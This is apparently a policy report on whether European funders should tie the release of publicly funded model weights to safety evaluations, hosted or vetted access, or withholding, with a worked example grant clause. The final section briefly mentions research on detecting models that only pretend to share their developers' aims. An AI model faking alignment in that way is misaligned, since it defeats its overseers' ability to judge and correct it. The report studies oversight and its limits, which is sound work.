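Under the policy, an institution that takes any federal life-science money must check all its life-science research, including work it pays for itself, and report the risky projects every year. European funders could likewise ask a grant holder about related models trained with private money. Otherwise, a developer that can train on its own machines as well as on public ones, as Domyn can, could publish a cautious version of a model under the grant and a more dangerous one outside it.

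However, the U.S. government exempts purely computational work from the ban, including the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign country or organisation on a list of concern is involved. Review begins when somebody proposes to make the agent. A federally funded team could therefore build a model that designs viruses and publish its weights without breaching this policy. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not call for banning AI in hazardous projects.

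That exemption makes sense if a design becomes dangerous only in the laboratory. It makes less sense for published weights, because the person who later makes the virus may be abroad, have no federal grant and never submit a proposal to anyone.

### Controlled access to human genomic data

A person's genome can reveal their identity and risk of disease, so geneticists cannot simply post their data online. NIH expects the researchers it funds to deposit large human datasets in controlled repositories. The best known is dbGaP, the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, which links genetic data with information about people's health and traits.

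To apply for dbGaP data, researchers from outside NIH must be tenure-track professors, senior scientists or the equivalent, according to NCBI's *Starting Point to Applying for dbGaP Data*. Doctoral students and postdocs cannot apply, though NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* allows them to work on a project that an eligible scientist oversees. An NIH data access committee decides whether the proposed research fits what the study participants agreed to. NIH grants access for one year at a time and only for the approved project.

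Waiting times seem to vary widely. In a response collected in NIH's *dbGaP Public Comments Data Submission Access Management*, one user reported that several committees answered within three working days, but that the National Cancer Institute's committee took about two months, although its charter promised 21 working days. The user complained that the delay was holding back cancer research, but there seem to be no public figures on how much research was lost.

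Breaches are better documented. By July 2018, NIH had approved 42,292 requests for data and identified 38 violations, or about 0.1%, according to its *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. Many were NIH's own mistakes, such as a software error that gave a scientist the wrong dataset. Others involved scientists who used the data for research they had not described. In one of the more serious cases, a user uploaded data to an outside sharing site, where three unauthorized people downloaded it.

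The penalties were mild. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) lists suspensions of one to six months, after which the scientist could apply again. NIH also asked people to destroy any data they should not have had and to confirm that they had done so. When one dataset turned out to include a participant who had withdrawn from the study, NIH obtained this confirmation from all 49 users who had downloaded it.

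The figure of 0.1% is probably too low. Users must report their own violations within 24 hours of noticing them, but NIH cannot see what happens on a university's computers, and some users will not have reported theirs. The figures also end in 2018, before NIH tightened its security requirements. Since January 2025, users have had to keep the data on systems that meet a federal cybersecurity standard, according to Dartmouth College's *dbGaP Data Management Process and Compliance Requirements*.

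Scientists often download genomic data, and a downloaded genome is as easy to copy as a file of model weights. NIH's control depends on its record of who received each dataset, an agreement signed by the scientist's institution, and the scientist's wish to keep working in the field. NIH can also end the right to use the data. A consortium could share weights with approved researchers on the same terms, but if it posted them publicly, it would not know who had them and would have no agreement to revoke.

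Even with approved researchers, leaks matter more for weights. A leaked dataset harms the people in it, but a single leaked copy of a model can supply everyone who wants one. If each of n holders independently has a probability p of letting a copy escape, the chance of at least one leak is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each holder independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 2% with 20 holders and 63% with 1,000. The true chance per holder is unknown. Most of NIH's 38 violations exposed nothing to the public, which suggests a lower figure, but a leading AI model would attract thieves who have little interest in a heart-disease study. The dbGaP approach therefore suits a few dozen research groups much better than the thousands of companies that European funders hope to serve. For most users, access to a model on the developer's server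 would be safer.

### Horizon Europe's security and ethics review

Horizon Europe already has a procedure that can restrict publication, so the EU does not need to borrow one from biology. Applicants assess their project's ethical and security issues in the proposal. Before signing a grant, the Commission or its agency screens proposals for serious ethical problems and examines the difficult ones more closely. If a proposal raises security concerns, it carries out a separate security review with help from national experts.

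In the security questions, applicants must consider whether the project will handle classified information and whether others could misuse its results, for example for crime, terrorism, or chemical and biological weapons. Reviewers can let the project go ahead unchanged, limit who may see certain results, require a security adviser, classify some of the work, or advise against funding it. Any restrictions take priority over the open-science duties in the grant agreement.

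The ethics questions have a separate heading for artificial intelligence, so reviewers look at AI projects, but the questions under it mostly cover issues such as bias, human oversight and whether people know they are dealing with a machine. The risk that a stranger could retrain a published model belongs under misuse, where applicants have to raise it themselves. A team that thinks of its model as a translation tool may not see a misuse risk to report.

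The Commission is not known to have used this procedure to keep a language model's weights private. This is only weak evidence that it never has, because review results go to applicants and are not normally made public. EuroLLM's developers had Horizon funding and published their weights, so any review of that project evidently did not prevent the release.

Formal classification would be a poor tool for a model like EUROPA, because classified information may be stored only on approved systems and read only by authorised people. Those rules would make it very hard to train the model on a shared supercomputer with partners in several countries. As a lighter measure, reviewers can mark a result as sensitive and attach a security recommendation. Under the standard grant agreement, the beneficiaries may then need the funder's written approval before disclosing it.

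If reviewers applied this to weights, the Commission could see the finished model's test results before agreeing to publication. The AI Act gives it no such right. But reviewers would have to spot the risk in the proposal, or the parties would have to amend the grant later. The risk is even harder to spot in competitions, because reviewers assess the project that runs the competition, usually before anyone knows who will win or what model they will build.

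## Whether funders should make release depend on evaluations or staged access

Horizon's security review can keep a model's weights private only if reviewers spot the danger in a proposal written before the model exists. A funder could instead include a condition in the call for proposals that postpones the release decision until someone has tested the finished model.

### Four ways to write a release condition

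| Option | Who decides | On what evidence | Who pays | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional open release | The funder, when it writes the call | None about the model, which does not exist yet | The developer, including for any tests the law requires | The duty to publish remains, and the developer has to breach it or ask for an amendment |
| Evaluation gate | Whoever the contract names, once, before release | Tests of the finished model, including after hostile retraining | The funder, preferably from a separate budget | The weights stay private unless a later test allows release |
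| Staged access | Whoever the contract names, before each step | Tests, plus what the provider learns while people use the model | The funder or the provider, for months of computing, vetting and monitoring | Access stays at the current step, or the provider closes the service |
| Data and code without weights | The funder in the call, or a panel as a fallback | A review of the data and of what retraining would cost | The developer, for cleaning the data and clearing the rights | The developer also holds back the hazardous data |

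With a single evaluation gate, the people deciding on release have only test results to go on. Staged access gives them more evidence. While people use the model on the provider's servers, the provider can see what they ask for and where its safeguards fail. Vetted researchers can then work with copies of the weights and find out what retraining does. Each stage is harder to undo than the previous one. A timetable of stages with no tests would only postpone release, so the model should have to pass an evaluation before each stage.

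Publishing the data and code without the weights is the opposite of what open-weight developers usually do. It lets outsiders check the sources and filters, but it keeps the model from malicious users only if training a copy is expensive. At the speed assumed for JUPITER, repeating Prelude's main training run would take about 375,000 GPU-hours, or €750,000 at an assumed price of €2 per hour. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3 million hours, or €6 million. A government could afford either sum, but a lone criminal could not. The Large AI Grand Challenge offered a weaker version of this option by letting its winners publish findings instead of a model, without requiring those findings to include the data or code.

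### The scheme in *Beyond the Binary*

Özcan and colleagues, at the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, wrote a proposal for tiered release in July 2025. It has four levels of access:

- Most models, including those already public, stay open to everyone.
- If a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers may download it. The precedents are dbGaP and UK Biobank, a British store of health data.
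- In a sandbox, people experiment with a model on somebody else's computers and never receive the weights.
- If no form of access is safe enough, the developer does not release the model at all.

A researcher download gives a few people full access to the model. A sandbox admits more people but gives each of them less access, so neither of these two middle levels is strictly more open than the other. The developer decides which level applies and pays for the access system.

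The proposal's main gap is that it has no thresholds and no criteria for moving a model between levels, beyond the principle that openness should be proportionate to demonstrated safety. Özcan and colleagues leave setting these to the public AI safety institutes. They recommend the UK AI Security Institute's "safety case" method, in which a developer makes a precise safety claim, presents the evidence and explains why it supports the claim. They also want the AI Office's network of evaluators to develop tests for open-weight models. They would prefer formal international standards, but these take too long to write. The levels could shift, for example if better methods of tracing copies made it safer to release stronger models.

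If a contract allowed release only "in proportion to demonstrated safety", a university could not know in advance whether it would be allowed to publish, and the funder would have nothing to enforce. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a later submission to the EU, is slightly more specific, though it gives no numbers. Its thresholds would depend on a model's capability, its domain and the setting in which people use it, and more advanced models would need progressively stronger evidence.

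To show why common standards matter, Özcan and colleagues compare two models from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison is weakened by the fact that general benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, as the paper concedes, and that Anthropic sells access to its models, so it had commercial reasons to keep the weights private anyway. Still, nobody had to apply the same test to both models.

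The paper's other recommendations are addressed to several groups:

- Safety institutes should bring in specialists on a permanent basis, as the international chemical weapons organisation does with its scientific advisory board, or work with security agencies that can use classified information.
- Developers should put effort into helping people adopt existing open models, rather than releasing ever stronger ones for the sake of openness.
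- Research funders should find out which published parts of a model add most to the risk, and pay for hostile testing, sandboxes and safeguards that survive retraining.
- Governments should prepare for misuse with public education, teams that track AI incidents, and tighter control of dangerous biological and chemical data.

Under the proposal, funders therefore pay for safety research. Making a grant's release requirement depend on the results would be a natural extension of the proposal.

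The think tank's later submission does deal with public money. It opposes blanket requirements for openness and suggests that public buyers should favour products with published safety evaluations over equally capable ones without them. It also suggests that the AI Factories, the EU's centres for AI computing, should favour applicants who propose open-source approaches. This could recreate the problem the tiers are meant to solve, because applicants would earn computing time by promising openness before anyone had tested the model. To avoid this, the AI Factories would have to give equal credit to applicants who promise to publish if the tests allow it.

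### What open-source advocates have proposed

*Beyond the Binary* takes its title from a dispute over whether openness has degrees. For the opposing view, Özcan and colleagues cite a 2025 article by Vidal whose title calls openness binary. The article was published by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source. That definition requires that anyone can use a system for any purpose without asking permission, so a model in a vetted-access stage doesn't meet it. But this argument is about what to call the model, and someone could accept it and still think the developer should wait before releasing the model openly.

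The definition matters more if funding depends on it. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) proposes that the EU adopt it as a "funding floor" and reward projects that go further under two other standards, including the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework. Under such a floor, a funder could not support a model that might end up in restricted access, unless the rule applied only to the final stage and allowed an exception for failed tests. The proposal would make grants much clearer about data and code, where current calls are vague, but it would also commit the funder in advance to publishing a model that nobody has seen yet.

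The Linux Foundation's European branch has given developers more cautious advice. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, warns them that the open-source exemptions are "not blank cheques" and that none applies to systemic-risk models. He points them to free evaluation software and welcomes a change in a draft of the Code of Practice that spared them from writing an acceptable-use policy. His guide and the Hugging Face guide it builds on are meant to help developers comply with the law, so neither is a position on what funders should require. Open Future announced the Commission's consultation on the open-source exemption without taking a side on conditional release. These organisations have argued about licences, definitions and paperwork, but none appears to have publicly supported or opposed safety tests as a condition of a research grant.

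Some opponents of compulsory openness are not particularly worried about dangerous models. The Centre for Future Generations notes that many smaller companies rely on intellectual property to make money and see mandatory open source as a threat. A funder that adds a safety exception should expect some grantees to use it for commercial reasons, which is one reason not to let the grantee alone decide whether its model has failed an evaluation.

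In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered the same question in its review of open weights. NTIA's *Policy approaches* lists a higher barrier to biological weapons among the possible benefits of restriction, and a loss of transparency among the drawbacks. NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds of concern and then possibly act. A grant condition could follow the same steps for one model at a time, and the funder would have a real model to examine.

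### What a funder's condition would add to Article 55

For models above the systemic-risk threshold, a funder's testing clause would partly repeat the law, which already requires providers to evaluate their models and reduce the risks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers following the Code go through the risk process before every major deployment decision, including significant updates. Each step of a staged release would probably count as such a decision. A funder that ordered separate tests for each step would waste money, so its clause should accept the tests the provider runs for the AI Office.

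The clause would add money for testing, because Article 55 puts the cost on the provider. A consortium that has to pay for hostile retraining from its research budget has a reason to keep the attack small, and a small attack makes the model look safer. A separate budget that can only be spent on testing removes that reason.

The funder could also prevent rushed testing by counting the release deadline from the day the evaluator reports. The provider must finish its assessment before release, but the Act does not set the release date. A grant often does, through a deliverable or the project's end date. A consortium that is running late will then be tempted to shorten the tests.

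The most valuable addition would be a clause freeing the grantee from its duty to publish if the tests go badly. At present, a provider under a contract like FINETUNE's decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, and may lose part of its grant if it decides the risk is too high. Few people judge their own work strictly under those terms. Guaranteeing the full grant either way would make it easier to report a bad result.

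In the EU, the Commission is both funder and regulator, which complicates release conditions. A provider could treat the funder's permission to publish as proof of compliance with the AI Act, so the contract should rule that out. The consortium might also be less frank with evaluators if the evaluation report went straight to the AI Office, which can fine the consortium. Sharing the final report with the Office seems unavoidable, since the Office can demand it, but the evaluators could keep their working notes.

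A release condition for models below the Act's systemic-risk threshold would be a new restriction, because the law does not require systemic-risk tests for them. A funder would need its own justification, which it has for small but dangerous models that the Act's rules miss. But most funded models pose no such danger, and full testing of a Latvian translation model, for example, would waste a small team's time.

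A sensible clause would therefore start with a short screening for all models and go further only in defined cases, such as training on restricted pathogen data or a hazardous skill clearly beyond that of existing open models. US biology funders designated only ten of 785 projects for special attention, which suggests few grants would reach the second step. Prelude would almost certainly pass the screening.

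For models below the systemic-risk threshold, the open-source exemption applies only once the weights are public under a suitable licence. A provider that stages access by starting with a hosted service therefore has to prepare the technical documentation for that period, even if it plans to publish the weights a few months later. A fully open project will have most of the material ready, but the funder should allow time to prepare the documentation.

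### An illustrative clause for a 500-billion-parameter model

The following clause is an invented illustration, and its figures do not describe EUROPA or any other real grant. Suppose a consortium plans a mixture-of-experts model with 500 billion parameters, of which 80 billion are active, and 15 trillion training tokens. The main training run would take

6 × (8 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

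The consortium expects fine-tuning and unpublished synthetic data to add 1.2 × 10^24, for a total of 8.4 × 10^24. This is below the threshold, but the true figure could be 30% higher, or about 1.1 × 10^25, so the parties plan for a systemic-risk model from the start.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Signature | The consortium submits its compute forecast. The parties agree on the tests, the limits, an outside evaluator and a decision panel. |
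| Half of the training tokens | The consortium updates the forecast and runs automated tests in biology and cybersecurity. |
| End of the main training run | The consortium repeats the tests and gives the evaluator access to the weights. |
| Day 0 | The consortium finishes fine-tuning and freezes the weights. |
| Day 45 | The evaluator reports on the final model, both as it stands and after hostile retraining. |
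| Day 60 | The panel chooses publication, staged access or refusal. |
| Day 90 | The time for an appeal runs out. |
| Every three months after a refusal | The panel compares the model with the newest open-weight models and reconsiders. |

The early tests are meant to give warning. If the half-trained model shows more knowledge of virology than the consortium expected, there is still time to change the rest of the training data. The tests cannot show that the model is safe to release, because fine-tuning may bring out abilities that were hard to see before.

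The funder sets aside 1% of the main run's compute, about 50,000 GPU-hours at JUPITER's assumed speed, for hostile retraining. An attack on this model with a hundred times as much text as the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models would take about 10,000 GPU-hours, so the evaluator could run nearly five. The funder also pays the evaluator's fee, whatever the result.

The panel has three members: a specialist in biological or cyber misuse, an evaluator who did not run these tests, and an experienced open-source developer. None works for the consortium or the unit that manages the grant. They first compare the retrained model with the best open-weight model available on the day of the decision, given the same retraining. If the new model is no better at the hazardous tasks, the consortium publishes the weights within two weeks. If it is clearly better, the panel has to judge its risk against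 the limits in the contract.

For a model that is probably safe but ahead of other open models, the panel can order six months of hosted access, with copies of the weights for up to 20 research groups in the last three months. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 500 gigabytes, so one running copy needs about eight GPUs with 96 gigabytes of memory each. Ten running copies would use about 350,000 GPU-hours in six months, which would cost €700,000 at €2 per hour. The contract has to name who pays for hosting, or the consortium will run out of money for it and press for early publication.

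If the panel refuses release, the consortium publishes a paper, a summary of the tests, its code and whatever data the evaluator considers safe. These replace the weights as the deliverable, so the funder cannot reduce the grant for improper implementation. A public body such as EuroHPC keeps an encrypted copy of the weights so that a later panel can still release the model, even if the company that led the project fails or changes owners.

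The consortium can appeal within 30 days to a second panel of three new members. It might argue that the evaluator tested the wrong version, made an error, or overlooked an open model with the same abilities. The weights stay private during the appeal because the panel could not undo their release. Appeals should be rare if the regular reviews work. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by two to seven months, so even a model that matches the best closed systems would probably lose its lead over other open models within a year, which would remove the main reason for refusal.

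The parties must also decide what happens if the panel misses its deadline. In this version, the funder starts paying for hosted access on day 61, and from day 120 the consortium may decide by itself whether to release the model, within the limits of the AI Act. A more cautious funder could treat a missed deadline as a refusal, but an understaffed panel could then block a harmless model for years, and grantees would learn to avoid the programme.

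The clause must bind every partner that holds a copy, because a single university could bypass the procedure by uploading the model. It must also cover the intermediate checkpoints that projects such as Apertus and OpenEuroLLM publish for researchers, because a checkpoint from 95% of the way through training is nearly the finished model. For models above the AI Act's threshold, the provider must still do its own assessment even if the panel approves release, and the model stays private if either of them finds the risk unacceptable.

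### How far a funder can trust the tests

Critics of evaluation gates can point to how badly developers now test open-weight models. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) checked the testing of 37 families of open-weight models, released between 2025 and April 2026, against four standards. Only one family met all four, and most met none. The researchers explain that most existing evaluation methods assume a closed model, whose developer controls how people use it.

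This finding shows that developers rarely run suitable tests, and a funder can change that by paying for them. It leaves open whether good tests would work, and the evidence on that is mixed. A gate is most reliable when the evaluator can compare the model with an existing open one, but in those cases the decision is usually to publish. For a model ahead of all the others, the panel has to rely on tests that predict real harm poorly. This is the best argument for combining a gate with a hosted period, which lets the panel wait for more evidence without overstating how precise the tests are.

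A funder that chooses unconditional release still faces this uncertainty. It too is judging the risk, and it does so before it knows more than the model's size and the applicant's name.

Funding agencies lack the expertise to test models themselves, but they can hire reviewers, as they do for most of what they fund. The harder problem is a shortage of evaluators who know both language models and either pathogens or network attacks. According to Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, a group of 400 members hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI has built a common format for evaluation results. The American government's testing centre has adopted it. The format lets a funder compare a report on its own model with reports on others, but it does not improve a poor test. Founders Pledge also warns that political support for Britain's AI safety infrastructure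 has weakened, so a three-year contract should not depend on one named institute.

Independence is probably a bigger worry than expertise. The officials who presented EUROPA as a frontier model would find it hard to tell the public a year later that it must stay private, and an approval from them would be suspect. They should choose the panel's members before training and then let the panel decide.

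### What waiting costs, and who gets in

Delaying release substantially reduces the value of a model that is useful mainly because it is new. If open-weight models keep improving as fast as they did between May 2025 and April 2026, a model would fall about 2.6 points behind newer ones on Epoch AI's index during a three-month gate, and about 5 points behind during a six-month hosted stage. The 5-point loss is more than half the recent gap between open and closed models. These losses matter to a funder that wants European companies to build on a leading model.

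However, most companies could start with the hosted version and switch to their own copies later. The evaluator can also do much of its work before day 0. The delay mainly affects those who need the weights at once, such as a hospital that may not send patient records to an outside server. It does less harm to models for small languages such as Maltese, which have few competitors. The clause delays only models that are ahead on a hazardous task, while the others are released about two months after their developers finish them. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for further safety tests and released it in August.

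No vetting system will treat people as equally as open release does, because vetting tends to favour those with institutions behind them. Doctoral students cannot apply for dbGaP data on their own, and a five-person company has no legal department to sign a security agreement. European funders have particular reason to care, since the Centre for Future Generations puts AI adoption at 17% among small and medium-sized companies and 55% among enterprises.

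A funder can reduce the unfairness by keeping the hosted service open to anyone with a verified account, making it free for small users, and asking for a research plan only from people who want the weights. It can also reserve some of the 20 copies for groups outside the large universities. An end date matters more than any quota, because it limits a well-connected laboratory's head start to, say, six months instead of letting it continue indefinitely. The clause should therefore require a new decision, with reasons, for every extension.

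### Independence from foreign suppliers and the effect of other open models

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, described EUROPA in the Commission's announcement as a project with "openness, trust and strategic autonomy at its core". But if the funder restricts the weights, users gain only some autonomy, because full control requires having their own copy of the model. A ministry that uses a hosted European model no longer depends on Beijing or California, but it does depend on the company that runs the servers, which can raise its prices or go bankrupt.

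A restriction does less harm to independence if a public body keeps the weights and guarantees the service. The funder can also license copies to hospitals, ministries and operators of critical infrastructure, much as the narrow reading of the FINETUNE call suggests, though each copy adds to the chance of a leak. Restricting a European model also harms independence less than it seems if the alternative is a Chinese model, because users would still depend on a Chinese company to publish the next version. The Centre for Future Generations calls this swapping one dependency for another. It adds that one serious incident with an open model could set back openness in general, as accidents set back nuclear power. That is speculation, but a funder whose flagship model caused the incident would struggle to defend its programme.

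One objection to restricting a model's release is that it achieves nothing if a better open model already exists. This is correct for nearly every model that European funders have supported so far, and the illustrative clause accounts for it by having the panel first compare the new model with its open rivals. People often use the objection to support the broader claim that restrictions on open weights are pointless in principle. The Tech Policy Press commentary *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that a ban would stop only law-abiding users because bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. The commentary compares this to the argument against gun control and still calls for banning models that fail a safety review.

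Peng's point is a strong argument against banning a model after publication, but it has little force against a grant condition, which applies while the grantees still control every copy. However, the funder can keep only its own model private. If a foreign developer publishes an equally capable one the following month, the restriction has delayed access by only a month. Whether that delay justifies the restriction depends on what defenders can do with the time. A month of early access to a model that finds software vulnerabilities could help the people who maintain browsers and operating systems a lot. Defenders may have nothing comparable to fix if the model gives general help with biology.

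### Whether any public funder has adopted such a condition

As of December 2026, no public funder appears to have made the release of a general-purpose model's weights depend on safety tests or staged access. Such a condition could still exist, especially for EUROPA, because public summaries may omit clauses in guides for applicants and signed contracts. Cineca's summary of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge mentions no such condition.

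FINETUNE comes closest to making release depend on evaluations because it calls for safety testing, but it sets no pass mark and attaches no consequence to the result. ERRIN's *Making available a high performing open-source European foundation model for fine-tuning*, a regional network's notice of the call, explains the open licence by its effect on European industry. A funder that wants to help European industry would naturally consider a project a failure if its model were withheld.

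A German competition shows that a public funder can already tie payments to staged reviews. SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, runs *Next Frontier AI* in three stages over 24 months. Up to ten teams receive as much as €3 million each, up to six continue with €8 million each, and up to three reach the last stage with €15.5 million each, for a maximum total of €124.5 million before tax. After each stage, a jury reviews the results and helps the agency choose which teams continue. The jury looks for breakthrough potential, and the published terms require neither open results nor safety tests. However, a funder could ask the same kind of jury to consider an evaluator's report before releasing the final payment.

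The next opportunity to set conditions on release is a 2027 Horizon topic described in CORDIS's *EU Frontier AI Initiative*. The topic will fund a frontier model with state-of-the-art performance that can use tools and solve problems autonomously. It will also fund safety research, including ways to detect models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. Applicants must propose benchmarks and measures of progress, and should share "communicable results" through an EU platform. The description does not specify whether those results include the model's weights, or what the project should do if its safety researchers conclude that the model is too dangerous to publish.
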